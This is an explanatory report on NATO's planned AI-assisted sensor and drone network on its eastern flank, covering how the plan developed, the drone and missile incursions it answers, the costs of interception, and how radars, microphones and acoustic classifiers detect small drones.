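# NATO's plan for AI-assisted drones and border monitoring on its eastern flank

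## What NATO is planning and how it became known

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) is an effort to link sensors, drones, weapons and command software along the eastern border of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries. The "eastern flank" means the members nearest Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, from Finland to the Black Sea. US Army Europe and Africa, which commands American land forces on the two continents, is developing the initiative jointly with Allied Land Command (LANDCOM), NATO's headquarters for land forces. The initiative became widely known in mid-August 2026, when Politico reported on it and outlets across Europe repeated the story.

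Skai.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει «ψηφιακή ασπίδα» απέναντι στη Ρωσία με drones και AI* (2026), a Greek report of 14 August, described a plan to connect thousands of drones, sensors and satellites to AI systems so that the alliance could spot violations of its territory early. Novinky's *Umělá inteligence zamíří do dronů NATO* (2026), a Czech report that credits Politico, also included autonomous robots in the network and gave a second aim, to keep human losses as low as possible. On 20 August, TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* gave the length of the border as 3,500 kilometres. In that account, AI helps detect and track threats and controls fleets of drones, while a person decides whether a drone may strike.

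Officials attribute this use of AI to a shortage of people. Maj. Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who manages the initiative's shared data network, said humans decide what a drone does but need not fly it, "because we don't have a million pilots". TechRadar ran the words "Millions of drones" above this passage, but Schiff was talking about pilots and didn't give a number of drones. Most of the August stories reported thousands.

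The system's planned location is also imprecise. Armenpress' *NATO seeks to strengthen eastern border with drones and artificial intelligence* (2026), which retells a Deutsche Welle report, describes the system as monitoring the borders with Russia and Belarus, but also as stretching from northern Finland to the Black Sea. Those are different areas, since Romania, at the southern end, borders neither country. The 3,500 kilometres is therefore a rough measure of scale.

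The sensors in this initiative have a military purpose. Its planners want them to "detect, track, and target enemy formations", and nothing in their statement of the concept concerns migration. The phrase "border monitoring" fits many of these reports but can mislead, because it also suggests the work of border guards, who look for smugglers and people who cross without permission.

### How the parts would work together

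To illustrate the plan, suppose a small drone flies low across the border from Belarus into Lithuania one night. A microphone on a mast near the border picks up its engine, and a few seconds later a radar in Poland detects something in the same place. The microphone and the radar are both sensors, a term for any device that detects activity, including cameras, radio receivers, satellites, and drones that carry any of these.

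Software matches the two reports to a single object and shows it on an officer's screen, next to the effectors within reach. An effector is anything that acts on a target, in this case a jammer that could cut the intruder's radio link, a gun, and an interceptor drone built to ram or blow up other drones. The gun is too close to a village, so the officer tries the jammer. When that has no effect, the officer approves the interceptor, which flies most of the way by itself.

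Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to striking it a kill chain. In its older form, information moves step by step through headquarters. The crew at the microphone would report to their unit, the unit to a national command post, and the command post to a Polish counterpart or any available gun crew. Each handover takes time, and one broken link stops the whole sequence. The initiative's planners want to replace the chain with a kill web, in which many sensors and effectors share one network (the "data backbone") and can stand in for one another. If someone destroys the microphone, the Polish radar still feeds the officer's screen.

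This explains why Maj. Matt Blubaugh, a spokesperson for US Army Europe and Africa quoted by TechRadar, said the effectiveness of a drone or sensor depends on "how well it integrates into the broader operational ecosystem". For example, even an excellent radar adds little to a web if it cannot pass on its data.

The Polish radar example describes something NATO has not yet done. In May 2026 Brig. Chris Gent, a senior NATO officer, told Rozouvan (2026, *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*) that the alliance hoped to pass targeting data between at least two eastern members through the backbone for the first time by the end of the year. An exercise in Latvia that month had linked sensors and effectors within one country only. TechRadar wrote that combat had already proved the model, citing the downing of an Iranian Shahed drone in Kuwait, but a single interception in one country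 is weak evidence that a network joining many countries will work.

Beyond dealing with lone drones, the plan's larger purpose is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. Under deterrence by punishment, the attacker may succeed at first but expects to be punished later. Manea (2026), in *CSDS-SWJ STRATEGY DEBRIEFS • 12/2026*, interviewed Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg, the planner at US Army Europe and Africa who led the initiative's development, and placed it firmly in the first category. The initiative is meant to prevent a fait accompli, in which Russia would seize some territory before the allies could respond, leaving them to choose between a costly war to retake it and accepting the loss. Manea suggests that forces and machines able to stop the seizure from the outset would be a stronger deterrent than a threat to punish Russia afterwards.

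### From "Line" to "Initiative"

The idea was thirteen months old when the Politico story appeared. Gen. Christopher Donahue announced it as the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line on 16 July 2025 at LandEuro, a conference of the Association of the U.S. Army in Wiesbaden, Germany. Defense News (2025) reported that day that Donahue spoke of standardised, data-driven systems, common launchers and cloud-based coordination, starting with the Baltic states. The same report already used the word "plan".

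American commanders wanted to start with existing equipment. Lt. Gen. Charles Costanza, who commanded the US Army's V Corps, told Defense News that Donahue "wants to go fast on this", in an interview that Army Times (2025) also carried in October. Costanza said the approach was to give soldiers available equipment, see whether the idea works and then expand it. NATO ran a first pilot in Lithuania that September, according to C4ISRNet (2026).

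Much of what readers learned in August 2026 had already been published. On 31 October 2025 the German newspaper Welt reported on a 4,400-page document, drawn up under LANDCOM with the involvement of all 32 NATO members. Stezhensky (2025), in *4,400 pages of defense*, relayed the report in English and described the document as a "sweeping plan" for a possible war with Russia, although its title was *Concept for the Deterrence Line on the Eastern Flank*. In January 2026 Gen. Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, told Welt am Sonntag about an "automated zone" along the border, where sensors would detect enemy forces and activate drones and semi-autonomous combat vehicles. AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026) reported his remarks internationally.

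The name changed from "Line" to "Initiative" in the first months of 2026. Donahue still spoke of the "Line" at a meeting of corps commanders in Izmir, Turkey, on 29 and 30 January, the UK Defence Journal reported. By May, Gent was talking to reporters in Latvia about the "Initiative". An official article on V Corps appears under both names. The U.S. Army has it as *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line*, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, has it as *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*. The DVIDS version uses the new name in the title and introduction but keeps the old abbreviation, EFDL, in the next sentence. The most likely reason for the change is that "line" suggests a wall of fixed positions, which the planners say they are not building.

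Some of the coverage under the new name is based on a leak. The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack* described internal papers obtained by the German tabloid BILD. BILD shared them within its parent company, Axel Springer, and Business Insider, which Axel Springer also owns, reported on them. The papers name Russia as the adversary and repeatedly use the phrase "Kill Web". Politico and Welt also belong to Axel Springer, so the stories in Welt, BILD, Business Insider and Politico provide less independent confirmation than stories from four separately owned newsrooms would.

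Headlines continued to present the initiative as about to begin. *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026), published on 4 December, covers one part of it, an initial, limited ability to counter drones that is due in 2027.

### Who runs it, and what stays with the member states

Donahue said in his Wiesbaden keynote that he commanded both LANDCOM and US Army Europe and Africa, according to the U.S. Army's *Transcript*. This makes it hard to say whose project the initiative is. Manea calls it the American command's warfighting concept and, a sentence later, a new NATO warfighting concept. Both descriptions are accurate. An American planner led the work and an American major manages the data network, while officers from other allied countries, including Lowin, have explained it in public on NATO's behalf. The text that sets out the concept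 also links it to the Army Transformation Initiative, the US Army's own reform programme.

Neither headquarters can build the planned system alone, because the weapons belong to the member states and each state controls how and where others may use them. DroneXL (2026), drawing on Politico, reported in June on a proposal to let NATO's top commander in Europe, Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, move air defences between countries and set their alert levels without formal approval from each government. The proposal implies that governments held that power at the time. *NATO Details Eastern Flank Deterrence Line With Unmanned Defensive Zone*, a Particle.news summary of Lowin's remarks, also describes implementation as the member states' responsibility. The two headquarters have written the concept and are developing the shared network, while 32 governments decide what to buy, what to connect to it and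 on what terms.

### What the concept statement contains

The clearest account of the initiative is a short concept statement reproduced by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group. In it, the planners define the EFDI as an "all-domain warfighting concept", meaning a way of fighting that covers land, air, sea, space and cyberspace together. They say it is "not a plan", although nearly every headline called it one, and that it is not a single military formation, a line on the map or a row of permanent defences either.

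A military plan assigns particular forces to particular tasks in a particular place. NATO already has such plans for its eastern members, called the regional plans. The concept statement describes the initiative as the "network, technologies, and tactics" needed to carry them out. Earlier coverage by NTSA described the "Line" as a plan to unify the regional plans, but in the 2025 keynote Donahue credited previous commanders with having already done that, which fits the concept statement better. The initiative is supposed to complement the separate fortifications that border countries are building for themselves, the Baltic Defense Line and Poland's East Shield.

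The planners arrived at the concept, by their own account, through analysis and a series of war games that exposed weaknesses in how NATO had designed and placed its forces. It has six main components:

- sensors that keep watch continuously, tied in with the barriers that NATO and individual countries plan;
- an uncrewed zone, a forward strip where machines and not soldiers meet an attacker first, aligned with the lines past which NATO intends to let no attacker through;
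- ammunition and supplies stored in advance;
- soldiers, both in the Forward Land Forces brigades that NATO keeps in its eastern member states and in other units already there;
- a command network that uses AI and live data;
- a programme of exercises, from rehearsals in headquarters and computer simulations to live training in the field.

The list includes combat brigades, so robots would not guard the border alone. The stated intention is to save soldiers for the moments when only they can manoeuvre and hold ground. The press has written most about the uncrewed zone, under names such as "autonomous zone" and "kill zone". NATO could expand this zone eastward ahead of a crisis "as authorities change", that is, as governments grant wider permissions. The statement contains nothing on whether such an expansion would stop at the border.

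The planners count 50 capabilities that the allies would have to develop and field to carry out the plan, and they give priority to five. One is a command network that can survive attack and uses AI to speed up decisions and predict what supplies units will need. This priority also covers protection, power generation and the manufacture of parts. Another is the permanent network of sensors. A third is uncrewed weapons to make up for a shortage of troops, including both those that fire straight at a target and those that fire over a distance at targets out of sight. A fourth is "launched effects", the US Army's term for small drones and similar devices that a vehicle, aircraft or soldier sends ahead, which are meant mainly to defeat massed armour. The last is cheap ammunition, both explosive and non-explosive, built with commercial technology so that the allies can afford large stocks.

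According to the statement, NATO would also use the initiative to test methods of attack, a purpose the August stories largely left out. If sensors and cheap drones can stop a Russian advance, similar Russian defences could stop NATO troops trying to retake lost territory, and the planners want to learn how to get through them. They present this as a way to restore allied territory if deterrence fails, but it means that "defensive network" describes only part of the programme.

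### Official texts, leaked papers and interviews

Claims about the initiative come from three kinds of source, which news stories tend to blend. The official texts set out its purpose, its components and its link to the regional plans, but give few quantities. The concept statement does not specify the number of drones, the length of border or the budget. NATO (2026), published on 7 July, states in general terms that drone incidents on the eastern flank have increased and that the allies are rapidly expanding their ability to produce, operate and neutralise drones.

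Leaked papers have supplied the most dramatic phrases, but perhaps less news than the headlines implied. On 17 August 2026, three days after the first retellings of the Politico report, BILD described another leaked document, NATO's Land Warfighting Concept, in which allied forces would strike Russian missile launchers and treat the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad as a priority target. The BILD papers name Russia, but so does the concept statement, repeatedly and in plain terms. NV's *NATO draws up land defense strategy to counter potential large-scale Russian attack* presented the Land Warfighting Concept as a defence plan. Kurs' *NATO prepares response scenarios for possible Russian attack in the Baltics* reported that a US military representative told BILD that assumptions about specific operations were speculative and did not represent the official position of NATO or of US Army Europe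 and Africa.

In October Bloomberg reported on another paper, Grynkewich's "theory of victory", a strategy for defeating a Russian attack quickly. The Straits Times carried the story as *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (2026). According to a Ukrainian summary, *НАТО розробляє план швидкої перемоги над російським нападом* (2026), allied land forces would first block an incursion under the EFDI, and other operations would follow. The EFDI is thus one part of Grynkewich's strategy, and details of the wider strategy do not automatically apply to it.

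Most of what the public knows about how the system would behave comes from officers' interviews with journalists, including Lowin's automated zone, Gent's cross-border test and Schiff's account of AI that flies drones. The assurance that a person will decide whether a drone may strike, repeated in many of the August reports, also comes from these interviews. The concept statement promises "AI-accelerated decision-making" but contains no such rule.

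## The Russian threat the system is meant to answer

Planners designed the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative around one threat, a Russian attempt to seize allied territory before NATO could respond. Their concept statement doesn't mention the drones and missiles that have crossed the border in peacetime, although press reports in August 2026 described early detection of these incursions as central to the system. Russia has never tried to seize territory from a NATO member, but the incursions happened repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and many of the drones were Ukrainian.

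### A quick seizure of territory

The planners start from three changes in land warfare, according to the text that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reproduces. They call one of them "the death of concealment", meaning that commercial satellites and billions of internet-connected devices expose large formations even far behind the front. They write that along the eastern flank, the time from detecting a target to striking it has shrunk to as little as three to five minutes. They don't explain the figure, which presumably comes from the war in Ukraine or from exercises, since nobody is fighting on the eastern flank.

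An attacker can also now use a weapon costing a few hundred dollars to destroy equipment worth millions. A defender who relies on interceptors usually pays more for each one than the attacker paid for the weapon it shoots down. The planners conclude that the side that runs out of affordable ammunition first will lose.

The remaining trend is that the size of a force still matters. Russia fights by attrition, which strains Western industry, and in 2022 it showed that it could deploy 120,000 to 150,000 troops within weeks. The planners expect Russia to use a similar force, supported by long-range strikes, to seize territory before the allies can respond coherently.

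These claims are in some tension, because an army of 120,000 cannot gather unnoticed if large formations can no longer hide. In the winter of 2021–22, American officials saw Russia's build-up and warned publicly of an invasion of Ukraine for weeks before it came. NATO would probably see an attack of that size coming too. Acting on the warning would be harder, because governments might disagree about whether the build-up was a bluff, and reinforcements take time to arrive. Reinforcements would also be as visible as the Russians, and the planners say that rear areas are no longer safe. This is a good argument for having weapons and supplies near the border beforehand. The argument is stronger for a smaller operation by troops already stationed close to the border, which would give much less warning.

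The 2022 figure is for an army that was not yet fighting a major war. On 1 December 2026 NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said more than 50,000 Russian soldiers were being killed or wounded each month, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Rutte has an interest in presenting Russia as desperate, but even at half that rate Russia would struggle to assemble a second force of this size while the war in Ukraine continues.

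### The drones over Poland in September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland over about seven hours. Early Polish counts put the number at 19 or 21, but prosecutors later settled on more than 30, which had come down in 27 places. Dutch F-35 and Polish F-16 fighters took off to meet them, supported by an Italian radar plane and a tanker aircraft. Several airports closed, including Warsaw's main one.

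The fighters stopped only a small share of the drones. Western officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Dutch F-35s shot down several and the rest crashed (*NATO Bulks Up Air Defenses with ‘Eastern Sentry’*). Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said up to four were shot down. A stray missile from a Polish F-16 destroyed the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola but did not explode. The magazine called the night the alliance's first collective air-to-air engagement against Russia.

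No one in NATO doubted that the drones were Russian. They carried no explosives, and prosecutors in Lublin described them as decoys. It was less clear whether Russia had sent them into Poland on purpose. Polish officials called the incursion deliberate, while Rutte and Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said two days later that they were still assessing it. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and Justin Crump of the risk consultancy Sibylline judged from its scale that it was almost certainly deliberate.

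Belarus, Russia's ally, said electronic warfare had thrown the drones off course. It had warned Poland and Lithuania that night that drones were heading their way, and it reported bringing some down itself. Russia told the UN Security Council that the drones it used against Ukraine that night had a range of no more than 700 kilometres and could not have reached Poland. The wreckage makes Russia's account very hard to accept. Belarus's account is at least possible, since jamming can mislead many drones at once, but more than 30 drones over seven hours are hard to explain as an accident.

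Poland invoked Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which obliges the allies to consult, and on 12 September NATO launched an operation called Eastern Sentry. France contributed three Rafale fighters, Denmark two F-16s and Germany four Eurofighters. An air defence warship also took part. Rutte and Grynkewich announced no extra American equipment. Grynkewich wanted the operation to cover the whole flank, from the far north to the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and to let NATO concentrate forces wherever a threat appeared.

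Eastern Sentry and the EFDI overlap in purpose but differ in method. Eastern Sentry moves existing aircraft, ships and ground-based defences to where commanders need them and improves communication between them. The EFDI would place large numbers of new, cheaper machines near the border in advance. Events in September 2025 showed that many small drones can get past a few patrolling fighters.

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

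In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its long-range attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and stray drones began landing in NATO countries nearby. One crashed in Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later another fell in Latvia, and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. On 29 March drones came down in Finland, one with an unexploded warhead. Ukraine apologised to Finland and said Russian electronic interference had probably sent the drones off course.

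The most consequential case came on 7 May, when two drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and struck a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. The strike damaged four empty tanks and hurt nobody. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that Latvian officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people and infrastructure. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then reversed that position and said drones must be shot down. He resigned within days, after Prime Minister Evika Siliņa demanded it, and she lost office in the political crisis that followed.

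Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them from their targets. Höller called this the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow uses the tactic, but Ukraine had a motive to blame Russia because its drones had just hit a friendly country. A drone's satellite navigation can be disrupted by jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the drone loses its position and may drift anywhere. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, which can steer the drone along a wrong course. Jamming alone would not show that Russia wanted the drones to land in Latvia, because it has an obvious reason to jam drones near its oil ports anyway. Proving that Russia aimed them at Latvia would require evidence that it spoofed them for that purpose, which Sybiha's statement did not provide.

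On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO's Baltic patrol shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The next day an alert stopped flights at Vilnius airport and sent Lithuanian members of parliament to a shelter. At least two drones came down without the armed forces noticing their approach. One came down in a Lithuanian field on 17 May, and the other in a Latvian lake on 23 May, where it exploded when it hit the water.

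On 14 August fighter jets shot down a drone near Balvi in north-eastern Latvia. The Latvian armed forces immediately blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to Radio Svoboda (2026), the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. Six days later they announced that the drone was Ukrainian, that it had come from Belarus and that an Italian jet had shot it down, Lrytas' *Latvija* (2026) reported, citing Reuters. They still considered Russian interference very likely. In October searchers in the Alūksne district found the remains of a military drone that had apparently entered Latvia six days earlier, according to DSnews (2026).

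Russia has used these incidents to accuse the Baltic states of opening their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. On 31 March the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would respond if countries did so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania denied the accusation in a joint statement. Vaidotas Malinionis, a Lithuanian military specialist, thinks Russia interferes with the drones to create the incidents and put pressure on its neighbours.

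Whatever Russia intends, the Baltic record suggests that much of a border defence's peacetime work would be finding drones, some of them armed, that a friendly country had launched at Russian targets, and deciding quickly whether to shoot them down over people's homes. This work is very different from stopping an armoured column, although some of the same sensors and interceptors could serve both tasks.

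### Russian missiles in Poland

The weapons that fell in Poland in the second half of 2026 were Russian and far more dangerous than the previous year's decoys. On 30 July a Kh-101, a long-range cruise missile launched from aircraft, came down near the Ukrainian border. Poland's deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, said it exploded on impact and that this type of missile can carry a nuclear warhead, according to Lrytas' *Lenkija* (2026). Tusk saw no reason to think Russia had targeted Poland, according to The Irish Times' *Nato says it will ‘defend territory’ after Russian missile crashes in Poland* (2026).

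Tusk reacted differently on 20 November, when three more objects fell in south-eastern Poland during a heavy attack on Ukraine. One landed about 35 kilometres from European troops who were exercising for a possible post-war mission in Ukraine. Tusk said the incident looked like "an intentional provocation", according to AsiaOne's *Russian missiles land in Poland, as Europe held military drills nearby* (2026). Officials first counted two missiles and a probable drone, but two days later prosecutors identified all three as Kh-101 cruise missiles. Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland* (2026) reports their preliminary finding that a plant at Dubna, near Moscow, made the missiles in the last quarter of 2026. Russia had still not commented on 22 November, according to DeCamp's *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland* (2026).

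The public evidence does not settle whether Russia meant the missiles to land in Poland. The case for intent rests mainly on where and when they fell, and it is weaker than it first appears. The exercise lasted two weeks, so any large Russian attack in that period would have coincided with it. The attack also had another obvious trigger, because President Vladimir Putin had vowed hours earlier to retaliate for Ukrainian strikes on the bridge to occupied Crimea. Poland's operational commander estimated that Russia used 72 Kh-101s that night (Vivdych, 2026, *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old*), so three strays would be about 4% of the total. The missiles' recent manufacture makes deterioration in storage an unlikely cause, but a new missile can still have a defect or be thrown off course by Ukrainian jamming. But three missiles crossing the same border in one night are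 harder to dismiss as an accident than the single one in July.

Rutte called the incident a "grave violation" and a consequence of Russia's war against Ukraine, which leaves open whether it was intentional. Tucker (2026) reported in *Europeans, with Ukraine’s help, brace for more Russian attacks* that US President Donald Trump played down the missiles.

NATO was already changing its air defences by then. In June it had considered giving Grynkewich more freedom to move them between countries. In September Altman (2026) reported, in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*, that the senior US Air Force officer in Europe was implementing a new plan amid Russian drone and missile incursions. After the November missiles, NATO sent a surveillance plane to Poland, and Grynkewich began examining what else to deploy. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argued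 that shooting down an approaching missile over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would be self-defence. On 1 December Rutte told reporters that the allies had "no consensus" on this, according to ABC News.

The EFDI's first stage, due in 2027, is for countering drones. An interceptor drone built to chase slow, propeller-driven aircraft is unlikely to catch a jet-powered cruise missile such as the Kh-101, so Poland will need conventional air defences against these missiles even if the first stage works as planned.

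### The cost of shooting down a cheap drone

The planners worry so much about cost because stopping a drone raid can cost far more than launching one. Suppose 20 drones cross the border at $10,000 each, for a total of $200,000. Four fighters stay in the air for seven hours at $40,000 per flying hour, which costs $1.12 million. They fire one $1 million missile at each drone, and every missile hits. The defence then costs $21.12 million, more than a hundred times as much as the raid. These prices are round assumptions, not the actual costs from September 2025, but even if the missiles cost half as much, the defence would still cost more than 50 times as much as the raid.

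If the defenders met the same raid with $5,000 interceptor drones and needed two for every target, the 40 interceptors would cost $200,000, the same as the raid. If the fighters still flew as a precaution, the total would rise to $1.32 million, which is more than six times the cost of the attack but about a sixteenth of the bill with missiles.

This sum leaves out the short range of interceptor drones. A fighter can cross a country in minutes, but a small drone has to start close to its target. With a launch site every 10 kilometres along a 3,500-kilometre border and 40 interceptors at each, NATO would need 14,000 interceptors, at a cost of $70 million, not counting radars, masts or crews. On any given night, most of them would be too far from any target, and the defenders would need good information to use the ones within range. This helps explain why planners talk about networks as much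 as weapons.

NATO can tolerate this imbalance in peacetime. It shot down at most four of the drones over Poland, and a few million dollars is little to a rich alliance. An expensive missile may also be worth firing at a cheap drone that is heading for a power station. In a war, the imbalance would be much harder to sustain. On the night of the November missiles, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that more than 400 drones and over 110 missiles were fired at Ukraine. Using million-dollar missiles against the drones alone would have cost $400 million in one night, and factories could not replace the missiles at that rate for long.

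### Russia's denial

Putin has repeatedly denied that Russia plans to attack NATO and presents the alliance as the aggressor. Vesti.ru (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported this view in August alongside American warnings of a possible attack. According to the outlet, Putin believes that NATO countries once limited themselves to supporting the government in Kyiv but now speak openly of preparing for war with Russia and are increasing their "offensive" budgets.

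European governments are rearming, and many of their officials talk about a war with Russia, but they began doing so on this scale after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian officials denied planning that invasion until shortly before it began, so their denials are poor evidence about what Russia will do. This doesn't mean an attack is coming, and Western intelligence services are more cautious than many headlines about their work.

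### How likely an attack is, and when

In August 2026, three people familiar with recent American intelligence assessments told CNN that Putin could try to test NATO with a limited attack on an ally within the next few years, according to CP24's *U.S. intel assesses Putin could launch attack aimed at testing NATO unity* (2026). The Wall Street Journal gave a more precise period, from autumn 2026 to 2029. The Intellectualist's newsletter *U.S. Intelligence Sees Risk Putin Could Test NATO* (2026) compared the Journal's report with one from CBS News and noted that neither described Russia as preparing to invade a NATO country.

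In these assessments, "attack" covers cyberattacks and other covert operations, unmarked armed groups occupying territory and, at the extreme, a small land incursion. The analysts rated the probability of a limited ground attack as low but expected it to rise. The officials who spoke to CBS thought Putin had become more willing to test NATO's unity and Washington's readiness to help an ally, but did not see this as a sign that he wanted a wider war.

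Hours after the November missiles, Lt. Gen. Matthew Jones, the UK's chief of defence intelligence, said he was confident Russia "does not actively seek war with NATO". His greatest fear was "a significant miscalculation", and he cited reckless Russian acts that could have ended much worse. His view is compatible with the American one, but the Americans describe a deliberate test, which a stronger defence might discourage. Jones is worried about an incident that gets out of hand, and in that case how quickly and accurately NATO identifies an intruder may matter more than how many weapons it has.

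Outside analysts also disagree about what Russia is already doing. Bronk and Crump considered the drones over Poland a deliberate act, and Malinionis sees deliberate pressure behind the stray drones in the Baltic states. If they are right, Russia has been testing NATO since at least September 2025. But if most of the incidents are by-products of the war in Ukraine, they are weak evidence of whether Russia would attack an ally.

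Politics in Washington makes any date less certain. Moscow has more reason to test American resolve if it expects the United States to hesitate, and the Trump administration intends to reduce US forces in Europe, which usually number about 80,000 troops. ABC News reported in December that the Pentagon had delayed the review that would set troop numbers. By then, the period in the Journal's report had already begun, but the EFDI's first counter-drone capability was not due until 2027.

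## Detecting intruders along the border

Most of NATO's air-defence radars were designed to find aircraft and missiles, and they often miss small drones. In October 2026 Lithuania's defence ministry said its surveillance systems were not effective enough against small, low-flying objects, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania flags drone detection gaps as new radars remain years away* (2026). Some potentially dangerous objects had entered the country's airspace and then vanished from the screens, and the ministry could not trace this to a single technical gap or blind spot. The EFDI's planners want to add thousands of cheaper sensors of several kinds and use AI to identify which signals come from an intruder.

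### Why radar misses small drones

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes from objects they hit. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the change in its frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar.

Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. Over flat ground, a radar's maximum range in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar on a 10-metre mast could detect an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 425 kilometres away, but a drone at 50 metres from only 42 kilometres. At 180 kilometres per hour, roughly the speed of a Shahed, the drone covers that distance in 14 minutes, and hills and forests shorten the warning further.

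Small drones also return weak echoes. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a drone reflects a hundredth as much energy as a fighter, the same radar can detect it at only about a third of the range.

Radars can also miss slow drones. The ground, trees and traffic all send back echoes, called clutter, which most radars remove by discarding whatever barely moves. A drone that flies slowly, or across the beam, has almost no speed towards the radar, so the filter may discard it too. Loosening the filter would not solve this, because birds fly at similar speeds and return similar echoes. Rozel, Brouard and Oriot, in *Polarimetric Adaptive Processing and Eigenvalue Detector for Counter UAVs radar*, tested a possible remedy at ONERA, the French aerospace research agency. They flew a drone at 5 metres per second in small circles and ovals about four kilometres from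 an experimental radar, so that its echo repeatedly merged with the clutter. Their best method used polarisation, the orientation of the returning waves, to distinguish the drone from the clutter. It beat some of the standard methods, but they analysed only four moments when the echoes merged, too few to calculate how often it would find a drone.

Short-range radars built for this job are hard to get quickly. Lithuania has ordered new radars that may take up to two years to arrive, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania expects air detection system to be partly operational by 2027* (2026). Euronews' *The Baltics need more drone radars, but European bottlenecks loom* (2026) described shortages across Europe. Lithuania has also installed passive radars, which pick up reflections of existing signals, such as television broadcasts. Because these radars transmit nothing themselves, they are harder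 for an enemy to find and attack.

### Microphones, cameras and other sensors

*Engineering and Constructing NATO's Technology-Forward Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Sawser, 2026), a US Army briefing, lists sensors that the planners have in mind, including microphones, tethered drones, long-range drones, and unattended ground sensors that detect sound, vibration, light, heat or radio signals. The vibration sensors would mainly detect vehicles and people on foot, which is as important as detecting drones if the aim is to stop a seizure of territory.

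Microphones can detect drones by the noise of their engines and propellers. This requires no clear view and gives off no signal, but the range depends heavily on how loud the drone is. The maker of an acoustic system shown at a Ukrainian defence exhibition gives a range of 200 to 300 metres for small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and up to five kilometres for Shaheds, NextGen Defense reported. Wind, traffic and machinery can drown out the sound. Sound also takes about 15 seconds to travel five kilometres, and a Shahed flies more than 700 metres in that time, so software has to correct for the delay before it directs anyone to the target.

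Radio receivers can detect drones by picking up the signals between a drone and its pilot. A Lithuanian volunteer unit has used the Chuyka 3.0, a portable Ukrainian detector with a range of up to four kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Lithuanian Drone Unit Deploys Ukrainian Chuyka Detectors in NATO Defense Drills*. It scans three frequency bands and can show soldiers the live video from an enemy drone's camera if the video is analogue. The US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment has experimented with radio detectors that soldiers carry, DVIDS reported. But a drone that follows a stored route can fly without transmitting. Some FPV drones exchange commands and video with the pilot through a trailing optical fibre, so radio receivers cannot detect them, although microphones can still pick up the noise of their propellers.

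Cameras record visible light or, in the infrared, heat. In clear air they can identify a drone from a few kilometres away, but fog, low cloud and snow block their view, and a small electric motor gives off little heat. They also have to be pointed in the right direction. At a distance of two kilometres, each pixel of a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view covers 1.2 metres, so a 30-centimetre drone fills only part of one. Zooming in to a one-degree view makes the drone about 16 pixels wide, which may be enough to recognise it, but the camera then covers a strip of sky only 35 metres across. Cameras are therefore better at confirming what another sensor has found than at searching.

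Raising a sensor extends its horizon. By the formula above, a radar on a balloon 3,000 metres up could detect a drone flying at 50 metres from about 255 kilometres away. However, crews have to bring balloons down in strong winds, and in a war a balloon would be an easy target. Patrolling drones can look behind hills and move to where commanders need them, but icing, wind and jamming can stop them. Sawser's briefing gives reaches of about 65, 150 and 300 kilometres for drones that carry sensors. These figures probably include the distance the drones fly, since the sensors on a small drone have a much shorter range.

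Satellites are the least useful way to detect a single drone, although they cover the most ground. A satellite in low orbit passes overhead in minutes and may not return for hours. Clouds block its cameras, but radar satellites can image the ground through them. Satellites are much better at finding troops, vehicles and launch sites before an attack.

### From a sound to a track

A border network would produce far more data than people could listen to or watch, so software has to do the first sorting. In *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, describe a detector that follows the usual steps.

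The software cuts the sound from a microphone into one-second pieces. It measures the energy in 80 frequency bands 100 times in each piece, which produces a grid of 8,000 numbers, called features. The steady hum of a propeller appears in the grid as a set of parallel lines, while a slammed door appears as a brief smear across many bands.

A neural network then converts the grid into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the sound contains a drone. The researchers trained it on recordings that people had labelled "drone" or "no drone", adjusting it until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software reports a detection. A lower threshold catches more drones but also causes more false alarms.

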